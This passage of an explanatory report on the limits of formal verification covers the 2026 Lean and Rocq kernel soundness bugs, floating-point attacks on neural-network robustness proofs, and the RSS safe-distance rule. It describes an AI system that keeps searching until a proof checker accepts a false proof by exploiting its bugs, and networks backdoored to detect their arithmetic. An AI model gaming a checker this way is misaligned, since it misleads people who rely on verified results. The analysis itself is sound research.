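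A second paper by Kobeissi (2026), *Verification Facade*, examines hax, the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code into F*, the language of its proofs. He wrote five demonstration programs that compile, pass their tests and translate without a warning, yet each contain a security gap. He planted these gaps, so they show what hax could miss but are not evidence that it has missed any in libcrux.

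### Bugs in the kernels of Rocq and Lean

A proof assistant is a large program, and its developers expect parts of it to contain mistakes. Many proof assistants therefore send every finished proof to a *kernel*, a small program that checks each step. A mistake outside the kernel may block a correct proof, but it should not get a false theorem accepted. A *soundness bug* in the kernel removes this protection, because it lets someone prove a contradiction and, from that, any theorem.

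In March 2026, after an AI-assisted search, seven bugs were reported in the kernel of Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant that CompCert's developers used for their proofs. In July, a flaw was also reported in Lean.

The release notes for Lean 4.32.1, dated 22 July 2026, describe a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect people who checked suspicious proofs with comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for this.

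The next bug was more serious. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. Lean accepted the "disproof", and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language.

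Three days later Gopinathan, who had tested lean-zip, reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains the fault in his *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). For certain complicated data types, the kernel first builds a simpler version of the definition. This step could drop parts of the original, which the kernel then never checked. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary source code, does check those parts, so an attacker had to bypass it and send the definition straight to the kernel.

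Comparator gave no protection this time, according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026). Nanoda did check the part that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it fail to check a name in one type of expression. The false proof contained an expression that Lean never checked and that nanoda wrongly accepted. Nanoda's bug had been fixed about a week before the report to Lean, so only older copies of nanoda accepted the proof.

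De Moura writes that Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

The release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (10 August 2026) list fixes for three further soundness bugs and another possible one. One of the three also affected people who used comparator without an external checker. The release notes for Lean 4.34.0 (14 September 2026) describe fixes for three more bugs that made it possible to prove a contradiction. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found all three with the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel and one was in the Lean runtime, where a counter could overflow and corrupt memory.

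### When a second checker helps

The usual defence against a faulty checker is to run a second one. The chance that both accept a particular false proof is

P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts | first accepts).

Suppose two checkers would each accept one false proof in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both accept one false proof in a million. If they have the same bugs, the second accepts every false proof that the first does, so both accept one in 1,000. If the second accepts a tenth of the false proofs that get past the first, both accept one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the rate under independence.

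Lean's checkers are far from fully independent. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives directly from Lean's own kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Lean4lean had the July bug because it followed that kernel's treatment of these data types. Another checker, sonanoda, is a modified copy of nanoda, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*.

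Separate authorship doesn't guarantee separate errors either, as the bugs behind the July and September fixes illustrate.

| Fault in Lean | What other checkers did |
|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a data type (July) | lean4lean had the same bug. Nanoda did not, but older copies accepted the Collatz disproof because of a different one. |
| A stored result that depended on the order of earlier questions (September) | Nanoda rejected the known exploits. |
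| A faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition (September) | Nanoda accepted the false proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug. |
| An overflowing counter in the runtime (September) | Checkers that do not use the Lean runtime were safe. |

The faulty test for propositions is surprising because Nanoda, which a different author wrote in a different language, accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel, while the checker that descends from Lean's kernel apparently would not have. The history of the code is therefore only a rough guide to which errors two checkers share. Checkers can also share errors through the runtime, as with the runtime bug, because lean4lean is a Lean program and runs on the same runtime.

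Commentators drew different lessons from the Collatz case. Brossard (2026) concluded in a public security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, that a second check had not been enough against this flaw. De Moura thought that independent checking still works, since the disproof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date.

De Moura is right that a second checker makes an attack harder. But multiplying the checkers' small probabilities of error only accounts for mistakes that arise by chance. An attacker can look for a bug in each checker and then build one proof that exploits both, as the Collatz disproof did. This can work whenever both checkers have an exploitable bug at the same time. If each had one on half of all days, independently of the other, an attacker could fool both on a quarter of days, even if both rarely made mistakes in ordinary use.

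### A mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code

In September, the security firm Trail of Bits used a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to publicise a different sort of flaw. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* concerns a Lean function that extracts part of a text. If a program asked for a slice at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text.

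Lean normally evaluates an expression from its logical definition, but for speed a user can run the compiled code instead and have Lean accept the answer as an axiom. Trail of Bits found that the two methods disagreed on the same slice. They used the mismatch to prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and derived Fermat's theorem from this contradiction. They found the mismatch while trying out a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

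Trail of Bits states that this was not a kernel soundness issue. The kernel applied its rules correctly to a false axiom, and the user had to choose to add the compiler to the trusted computing base. Lean can also list the axioms behind any theorem, and the extra one appears in that list. By contrast, Brossard reports that the Collatz disproof showed no dependence on any axioms.

For someone who wants to run verified software, however, the mismatch may matter more than a kernel bug. Proofs about a Lean program concern its logical definitions, but the user runs compiled code. Where the two disagree, a valid proof written in good faith can describe something the program does not do. This is a model–reality gap inside a single tool. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days of the report.

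### Are errors in proof checkers still too rare to matter?

Experts have long known that proof checkers contain bugs, but many worried more about other sources of error. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, once told its mailing list that he had never seen "a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs" in a prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Ramana Kumar, who later published the Collatz disproof, took part in the same discussion.

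Paulson's observation about honest work has held up fairly well in 2026. The three flaws that Lean's developers fixed in September all require a deliberately constructed input, and the developers say that people who check only their own ordinary source code need not worry. None of the Lean bugs is known to have invalidated a genuine result. The errors in libcrux were of the kinds Paulson had warned about.

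His observation, though, concerned people who believed their theorems and made mistakes by accident. An obscure kernel bug is harmless if nobody ever hits it, but AI systems can search for such bugs on purpose. Brossard quotes de Moura as saying of the July bug, "This is going to keep happening."

The way a proof was found therefore affects how strongly its acceptance supports the statement. Suppose people ask an AI system to prove 1,000 statements about programs, of which only 100 are true. It proves 50 of the true ones and, by exploiting a bug in the checker, also gets proofs accepted for 1 in 100 of the false ones. Nine of the 59 accepted proofs, or about 15%, are then for false statements. A human author who wanted a real proof would almost never produce one of those nine. A system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might, even if nobody intended an attack.

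P(not A), Ord and colleagues' term for the chance that the argument is unsound, depends on how hard somebody has searched for a false proof and how surprising the theorem is, so it is no longer a fixed property of the checker. Few mathematicians would have believed a disproof of the Collatz conjecture just because it passed two checks, but a false theorem that some routine piece of software is secure would attract much less suspicion.

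The same searches help to repair the checkers, since each of these bugs led to a fix. Lean's developers have also added further checks to the kernel and promised to invest in independent checkers. Nobody knows how many bugs remain. New ones were still turning up in September, almost two months after the first July fix. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson wrote of Isabelle that "a new and monstrous bug" might appear the next day for all he knew.

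A kernel bug at least has a simple remedy. Anyone who has kept a proof can rerun it on the corrected kernel, as Brossard advises organisations to do, and the proof will fail if it relied on the bug. Rerunning the proof won't expose a wrong specification, because the corrected kernel has nothing to compare the specification with.

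## Robustness proofs for neural networks and real computer arithmetic

Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can sometimes change a neural network's answer. A robustness proof rules this out near one particular input by showing that the network makes the same decision for every input within a distance ε of it. This set of inputs is called the *ε-ball*. In an image, each pixel value usually runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Researchers measure distance either by the largest change to any single value or by the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

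Proof has a clear advantage over testing because there are far too many images within a given distance of the original to test one by one. However, most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, while computers round the results of their calculations.

### Interval analysis of one neuron

*Interval analysis* is one of the simplest ways to prove robustness. It runs the network's calculation on ranges of values instead of single values, starting with ranges wide enough to contain every input in the ball.

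A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant called the bias. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, and the network answers "yes" whenever z is positive. At x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, z is 1, so the answer is "yes". Now let each input change by up to ε = 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. Then:

- 2x₁ lies between 1.0 and 1.4;
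- −3x₂ lies between −1.5 and −0.9;
- z lies between 1.0 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.5 and 1.4 − 0.9 + 1 = 1.5.

The whole range is positive, so no input in the ball can change the answer. For any ε, the lowest possible z is 1 − 5ε, so the proof works for every ε below 0.2.

In a larger network, interval analysis passes the ranges from one layer to the next and treats them as independent, even when they are not. If two neurons both output the same value x, between 0.5 and 0.7, their difference is always 0, but the analysis gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. It can therefore fail to prove a true statement, which makes it *incomplete*. It is still *sound* in exact arithmetic, meaning it never proves a false one. *Complete* verifiers search more thoroughly and either prove the property or find a counterexample.

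### When the order of addition matters

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in *floating point*, which keeps a fixed number of digits. Double precision keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Around 10¹⁶, neighbouring double-precision numbers are 2 apart, so the computer rounds 10¹⁶ + 1 to 10¹⁶. So (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1.

Suppose a verifier adds these numbers in the second order. Every step is exact, so it computes the correct mathematical answer, 1. If the deployed network adds them in the first order, it outputs 0. This illustrates the difference between two properties defined by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025). A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if its bounds always contain the exact mathematical output, and *practical soundness* if they always contain the deployed network's output.

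A verifier given the order of operations could allow for rounding by rounding its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up at each step. The range would be 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁶ + 2 after the addition and 0 to 2 after the subtraction, and this final range contains both answers. But there are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and which one is used depends on the software library and the chip.

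Rounding can also break a seemingly obvious mathematical property. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, a function some networks use, which divides x by |x| + 1. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always rises as x rises. In single precision, which keeps 24 binary digits, it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 but falls to about 0.93749994 when x is about 15.000003.

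### Networks and images built to defeat the proofs

An early demonstration came from Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained small networks on two standard collections of images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They then attacked the proofs of MIPVerify, a complete verifier, in three steps:

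1. They took an image that the verifier had proved robust and dimmed it until the proof only just held.
2. They used the verifier to find an image in the ball that came very close to changing the network's answer.
3. They made random changes of up to two ten-millionths to its pixel values, staying inside the ball, until the answer changed.

The test covered 32 images from each collection and five ways of running the network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, it produced an image that the proof had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

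These networks were trained with no intent to fool the verifier, but the attack needed images adjusted to the limit of what the verifier could prove. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust and none of the dimmed ones. Its conservative bounds left room for rounding errors. Jia and Rinard could defeat CROWN only with a network designed for the purpose. They also warn against checking ε = 0.1 and then claiming robustness only for 0.09999, because nobody knows in advance whether that margin is large enough.

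Szász and colleagues went further and built networks that detect where they are running. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes these networks as having a backdoor triggered by the order of addition or the precision of the arithmetic. The sum above could serve as such a trigger. A neuron that computes it outputs 1 in one order and 0 in the other, and the rest of the network can behave well on a 1 and badly on a 0. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable to such attacks.

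These are all adversarial constructions, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. Murray provides better evidence about ordinary networks, from tests of Tobler and colleagues' robustness checker. The checker has a machine-checked proof and does its own calculations in exact fractions, but Tobler and colleagues had noted that its results hold only if the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

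The checker uses the *margin*, the winning class's score minus a rival's. It first finds a *Lipschitz constant* L, a limit on how fast the margin can change as the input changes. If the margin at the given input is greater than L × ε for every rival, no input in the ball can change the answer. L is usually an overestimate, which leaves slack that might absorb rounding errors.

On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for balls with a radius between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search through ordinary test images found none. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the margin that most images have.

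Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. In single precision, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding causes large errors in the small differences that determine the answer. The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the checker certified 9,549 of the 10,000. For 24 of those certified images, the search found another image within the usual radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks led to 204 and 370 false certificates.

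If users trained the network themselves, rounding is unlikely to undermine a proof unless an attacker can tune the input very finely. Rounding is a serious concern when the network comes from an untrusted supplier, because a checker that assumes exact arithmetic gives nearly the same results for an honest network and one altered to exploit rounding.

### Repaired verifiers and their cost

The arithmetic gap can be modelled. Murray's repaired checker requires

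margin − L × ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0,

where E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the given input and E₂ bounds it everywhere in the ball. There are two error terms because the Lipschitz limit holds only for the exact network. The argument has to pass from the computed margin to the exact one at the given input, and back again at the other input.

The bounds hold for any order of addition, so they can be wide. When a neuron adds n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values, plus a tiny allowance for numbers close to zero. Here u is 2⁻⁵³ in double precision and 2⁻²⁴ in single precision. For the three numbers in the earlier example, the limit is about 6.7. This covers the actual error of 1 but is much too wide to distinguish 0 from 1.

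The checker therefore certifies fewer inputs. It can recover some of the lost ones by also running the network in double precision and measuring the error in the single-precision values. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray could certify.

| Test data | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
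| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

The photographs lose the most because their pixel values add up to a large input compared with the tiny ε, and rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. A network of the same design lost only 1.2 percentage points on handwritten characters.

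The repair takes between 2 and 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. Finding the limits on each layer takes up to about three minutes per network, whereas using exact fractions took tens of hours for the photograph network.

An older tool, ERAN, also accounts for rounding, but its single-precision mode verified at most 0.02% of test images on four of the five networks compared. Neither tool certified anything in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a limitation because Manino and colleagues note that specialised AI chips may favour 16-bit and even 8-bit formats.

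Murray's theorems, checked in Rocq, still depend on assumptions about the machine. They require standard rounding after every operation, so they don't cover chips that merge several operations into one. The experiments didn't use TensorFlow, a common library for running networks, because it replaces the smallest numbers with zero. The checker is an unverified Python program, so it is part of the trusted computing base, along with compilers and runtimes. The repair replaces a false assumption about arithmetic with a short list of assumptions that an engineer can check against a particular chip and library.

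Another approach is to verify the code that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%, so roughly a fifth of their verdicts were wrong.

Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding problem by *quantising* the network, which restricts its weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps. If the true result must be a whole number of steps and the error is less than half a step, rounding to the nearest step recovers the exact answer. But quantising can change a network's classifications (SPLASH 2025 conference abstract), so the proof has to be about the quantised version.

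### Changes outside the ball

Even with perfect arithmetic, the proofs would not cover inputs outside the ball, and the balls in these experiments are very small. The radius for the colour photographs was 0.141, and each photograph has 3,072 values. Raising every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, makes a photograph barely visibly brighter but moves it √3072/255, or about 0.217, which puts it outside the ball.

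For the handwritten digits, Murray used a radius of 0.3. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, so rotating a digit or shifting it sideways will usually take it well outside that radius. Dimming an image can also take it outside the limit under the other measure of distance. With the ε of 0.1 that Jia and Rinard used for digits, making an image 20% darker changes a white pixel by 0.2, twice the limit. Their attack relied on dimmer copies for which the proof failed, though it had succeeded for the original.

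Even an input from outside the training data can get a valid robustness certificate. A network trained only on digits must classify a letter as some digit. If that digit's score is far enough above the others, the checker will certify that small changes to the letter do not alter the classification.

A robust answer can also be wrong for familiar kinds of input. Assuming exact arithmetic, Murray's checker certified the network's answers as robust in 82.88% of the particle-physics test cases, but only 62.69% of the cases were both certified and correct. The network's answer was therefore provably stable but wrong in about a fifth of all cases.

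Engineers can write a broader specification. Manino and colleagues define a specification generally as a requirement that any input in one stated set produce an output in another. The input set could include every copy of an image up to 20% darker or rotated by up to ten degrees, if the verifier can handle it. But somebody has to think of each type of change first, and nobody can list everything that might appear in front of a camera. Rounding is different because it follows rules that the makers of chips and libraries can write down. Researchers publish the proof's limit, ε, with their results, but few readers would guess that an ε of 0.141 excludes a photograph one step brighter.

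## A proven safe-distance rule for self-driving cars

A rear-end collision is much easier to specify than everything a camera might see. Whether one car will hit the back of another depends on only a few numbers, such as their speeds, the gap between them and how hard each can brake. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, used such numbers to define safe driving mathematically. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted a proof because they calculated that showing sufficient safety from mileage alone would take about 30 billion miles.

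No car can rule out every crash. If it is boxed in on a motorway and its neighbours steer into it, it has nowhere to go. RSS therefore has a more modest aim, which is that a self-driving car should never cause a crash and should make allowance for other people's reasonable mistakes. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on your right of way.
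4. Take care where you cannot see well.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The model defines when a situation is *dangerous* and what *proper response* each road user must then make. When one car follows another, the situation is dangerous if the gap is shorter than a safe distance. The rear car then has a short time to react, after which it must brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

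The main theorem is that if all road users always respond properly, no collisions occur. Two cars that start at a safe distance cannot collide without first getting dangerously close. When they first get that close, the gap is by definition still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time. By responding properly, they therefore reach the next safe situation without a collision, and the same argument applies again from there.

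Under RSS, anyone who fails to respond properly is responsible for the crash that follows. A car can therefore keep to the rules and still hit somebody. If a pedestrian steps onto a crossing against a red light, too close for an approaching car to stop, the car is not responsible. Sometimes neither party is responsible, as when the car ahead swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle and the car behind, with no room to swerve, hits the stationary vehicle. RSS lets the following driver assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) adds that RSS can assign blame wrongly when a vehicle departs from the proper response in a way that helps other road users.

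### The safe distance on a dry road and on ice

The safe distance between two cars driving in the same direction is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max),

or zero if this comes out negative. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ, the rear car's response time;
- a, the most the rear car might accelerate during that time;
- b_min, the least braking the rear car will then apply;
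- b_max, the hardest braking it assumes the front car might apply.

The terms with v_r ρ and ρ² together give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, assuming the worst case, that it speeds up until then. The formula then adds the rear car's braking distance and subtracts the front car's.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then

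d = 15 + 0.375 + 31.5²/8 − 30²/16 ≈ 83 m.

If the rear car's tyres are on ice and it can brake at only 2 m/s², its braking distance doubles from 124 m to 248 m, and the safe distance rises from 83 m to about 207 m. A car that still assumes dry-road braking and keeps 83 m back satisfies the rule as the car computes it, but is unsafe. If the front car brakes as hard as the rule allows, the rear car hits it at about 22 m/s, or 80 km/h.

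This does not contradict the theorem, because the rear car did not brake at b_min. Ice was not an unknown unknown either, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. The car in the example had the right formula but had not identified the road surface.

The safe distance is very sensitive to the two braking assumptions, as the table shows for the same speeds, response time and acceleration.

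| Rear car brakes at least (m/s²) | Front car brakes at most (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 83 |
| 4 | 10 | 94 |
| 4 | no limit | 139 |
| 2 | 2 | 38 |
| 2 | 8 | 207 |

If both cars are on ice, the safe distance is shorter than on a dry road because the front car also takes a long time to stop. The worst case is ice under the rear car alone.

If the rule sets no limit on how hard the front car can brake, it treats every car ahead as stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally that way. They add that drivers at 30 m/s commonly keep much less than 45 m apart, so even 83 m is cautious by human standards. They conclude that regulators should set the values, because someone has to decide which behaviour a driver may reasonably ignore.

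### Friction, slopes, curves and sensors

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined what it would take to know these values on a real road. They found many problems, even though Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the research and employed Weast.

The maximum braking force is the coefficient of friction, μ, times the force pressing the car onto the road. On level ground this limits deceleration to 9.8μ m/s², so the icy road in the example has a μ of about 0.2. On a downhill slope, gravity also pulls against the brakes. With the same μ, a 10% gradient reduces the maximum deceleration to about 1 m/s², and on a gradient of more than 20% the car could not stop.

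A car also needs friction to go round a bend. If its tyres can supply 8 m/s² in total and the bend takes 6, √(8² − 6²), or about 5.3 m/s², is left for braking. Brakes can also overheat or get wet, and tyres wear down. The rear car has even less information about the car in front, whose owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. Grip can differ even between two cars on the same stretch of road. Koopman and colleagues describe a front car that brakes on a cleared track through snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, is on ice.

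Sensor errors are harder to bound. A string of bad readings is always possible, however unlikely. Taking more readings makes it less likely, but a car that has to react within a fraction of a second may not have time to take enough.

Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula itself, by modelling how the two cars move. The formula compares where the cars stop, but a car with better brakes than the one ahead can hit it while both are still moving. Suppose a car doing 30 m/s has a b_min of 8 and comes up behind a lorry doing 25 m/s with a b_max of 4, with ρ and a as before. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the car needs about 12 m because it keeps getting closer to the lorry for 2.6 seconds, until their speeds match.

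The original proof assumes that b_min is less than b_max, but this appears only in the middle of the proof, not in the statement of the result, so a programmer who copied the formula could easily have missed it. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected version, and Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, later listed the inequality among the rule's conditions and called it crucial.

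Their main worry, though, was that a rule safe enough for the worst conditions would keep cars farther apart than people would accept in ordinary ones. For two cars travelling at 25 m/s, they calculated that a car with excellent brakes could safely follow 1.4 m behind one with poor brakes, while a car on ice would need 727 m behind one that might stop almost instantly.

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, each with its own limits on braking. Engineers would prove the rule safe within each set, and software would judge which set applies. The software could switch to the set for icy roads before a bridge when the temperature is near freezing. They acknowledge that this may look like "just shuffling uncertainty around", but argue that it puts the uncertainty into a more useful form.

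It does make the problem easier to test, since engineers can drive over icy bridges and count how often the software picks the wrong set. But that count gives only an estimate of the error rate, based on the trials observed. If the software misses one icy stretch in a thousand, the proof gives no assurance on that stretch, so the car's overall safety is limited by how accurately the software identifies road conditions.

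### Separating the theorem from its conditions

*Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) makes this division explicit. It splits the safety claim into a lemma, that no collision occurs if all vehicles follow the rules, and an assumption, that they do follow them. Only the lemma needs a mathematical proof, so the proof can ignore the cars' software, which would be extremely hard to model.

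Hasuo also points out that the rule replaces a question about the future with a condition on the present. A monitor can check from the current speeds and positions whether the gap is long enough. If it is about to become too short, the monitor can switch control from the complicated driving software to a simple braking program. Engineers then need to verify only the monitor and the braking program. After a crash, investigators with the recorded speeds and positions can check who broke the rule.

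However, each rule covers only one kind of situation, and Hasuo says the number of situations is huge. Haydon and colleagues cite a case in the CARLA driving simulator where a self-driving program behaved dangerously at an intersection despite an RSS safeguard. The safeguard was essentially the car-following rule, which does not address crossing traffic.

Haydon and colleagues derived a rule for one such case, a car that turns across the path of an oncoming one. Their program computed the starting positions and speeds from which the turning car can safely brake to a halt. They then simulated 2,916 combinations of position and speed, each with eight different behaviours of the oncoming car. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the rule's condition led to a collision. Of the other 620, 558 led to at least one collision, so the rule was seldom too cautious.

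These simulations support the algebra and show that the rule is usable. They provide no evidence about real drivers, because the simulated oncoming car always braked when it detected the other car in its way.

### Deciding what is reasonably foreseeable

IEEE, an engineering body, has tried to settle which assumptions a self-driving car may make. Its standard 2846, published in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in a set of common situations. When one car follows another, developers must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle in front. An overview of the draft by IEEE (2022) gives this limit only as a symbol, but German rules set a number. They let a self-driving car assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², which would raise the safe distance in the example above from 83 m to 94 m.

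Choosing such numbers is difficult. The working group's review of published measurements includes average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for pedestrians at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for a runner, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. A car that allowed for a sprinter behind every parked van would hardly move, but an ordinary jogger would exceed an assumed limit of 2 m/s. IEEE (2024) has since published guidance on how to choose and validate the values.

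The overview defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition is sensible for engineers, but it excludes unknown unknowns, because nobody can measure or estimate their rate. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, also states that perception and prediction errors are outside the standard's scope and that the standard does not guarantee the whole system's safety.

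### Measuring the assumptions

Supporters of RSS can reply that its assumptions are at least explicit. An engineer can test a car's brakes on ice, time its response and compare both with the values in the formula. This is an advantage over driving software that nobody can inspect. Engineers still need to recheck the values when the design changes. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the rule to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. In the dry-road example, each extra tenth of a second of delay would add about 5.5 m to the safe distance.

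Other road users' limits are harder to measure. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, estimates their braking and acceleration limits from recorded movements, partly to make the rule less cautious. But the braking in those recordings may be much gentler than the hardest braking possible. An hour of steady cruising, for example, provides almost no evidence of how hard a car can brake. Setting b_max this way replaces an assumed limit with an uncertain empirical tail estimate.

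*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) adds a car that behaves dangerously to recorded traffic. To help decide who was responsible for the resulting conflict, it sends a second car along that second car's own recorded path, with a reference model controlling the speed. The main reference model brakes gradually, which is closer to how people drive than a rule that switches between safe and unsafe. RSS is one of two backup models used to test whether the verdict depends on the choice of model. This test does not measure how many crashes RSS would prevent.

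Recent simulations also show the drawbacks of caution. When *SanDRA* (2025) added formal traffic rules, including a safe-distance rule, to the checks on a driving system based on a language model, the simulated car kept its distance better but made more emergency stops and covered less ground in dense traffic. *ScenePilot* (2026) traces the caution of RSS mainly to the response time and low braking it assumes, the same values that protect a car on a slippery road.

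### Hazards without a variable

The formula can represent many strange events as changes in braking. Hasuo excludes the case of a comet hitting the car in front, and Koopman and colleagues mention a falling boulder. Either would stop the front car faster than b_max allows. Koopman and colleagues also mention a spilled cargo of slime eels, which would reduce the rear car's braking below b_min. A low enough b_min would allow for the eels even if the person who chose it had never imagined them, so the formula covers some unforeseen causes, as long as their effect is on braking.

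The formula cannot represent some other hazards. It takes the position and speed of the car ahead as given, so it cannot help if the sensors miss that car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensor errors in a separate, statistical part of their paper. Koopman and colleagues list mudslides among the things that affect braking, but a mudslide can also sweep a car off the road, which no value of b_min describes.

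They do suggest a fallback, usually stopping the car, for conditions outside every set the engineers have defined. This could help with a hazard nobody had listed, provided that the car detects that something is wrong and that stopping is safe, which it may not be on a road about to be covered by mud.

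## Failure-free driving miles, alone and combined with a proof

The best argument for judging self-driving cars by their mileage is that a count of crashes includes those caused by hazards that no formula has a variable for, such as a mudslide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turned to proof because they thought it was impractical to drive the necessary distance, but robotaxis have since driven far enough to answer some of the safety questions.

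### How many miles it takes

In the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars match that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports this figure from the study. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

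The 95% bound of 3/n applies only in the best case, when no one dies in n miles. After one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the required distance to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, rather than just set an upper bound on it, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

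The problem is older than self-driving cars, and it is worse for aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than once in 10 million to 1 billion hours. One computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to support the strictest target.

Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these models also need far too much testing. The other shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can take over when another fails. As with two proof checkers, engineers can multiply the two probabilities of failure only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can establish this at the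 rates aircraft need, because an experimenter would have to measure how often both versions fail together, and those joint failures are also too rare to count.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, looked at what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and nobody had any prior reason to favour one failure rate over another. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then

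t / (t + s).

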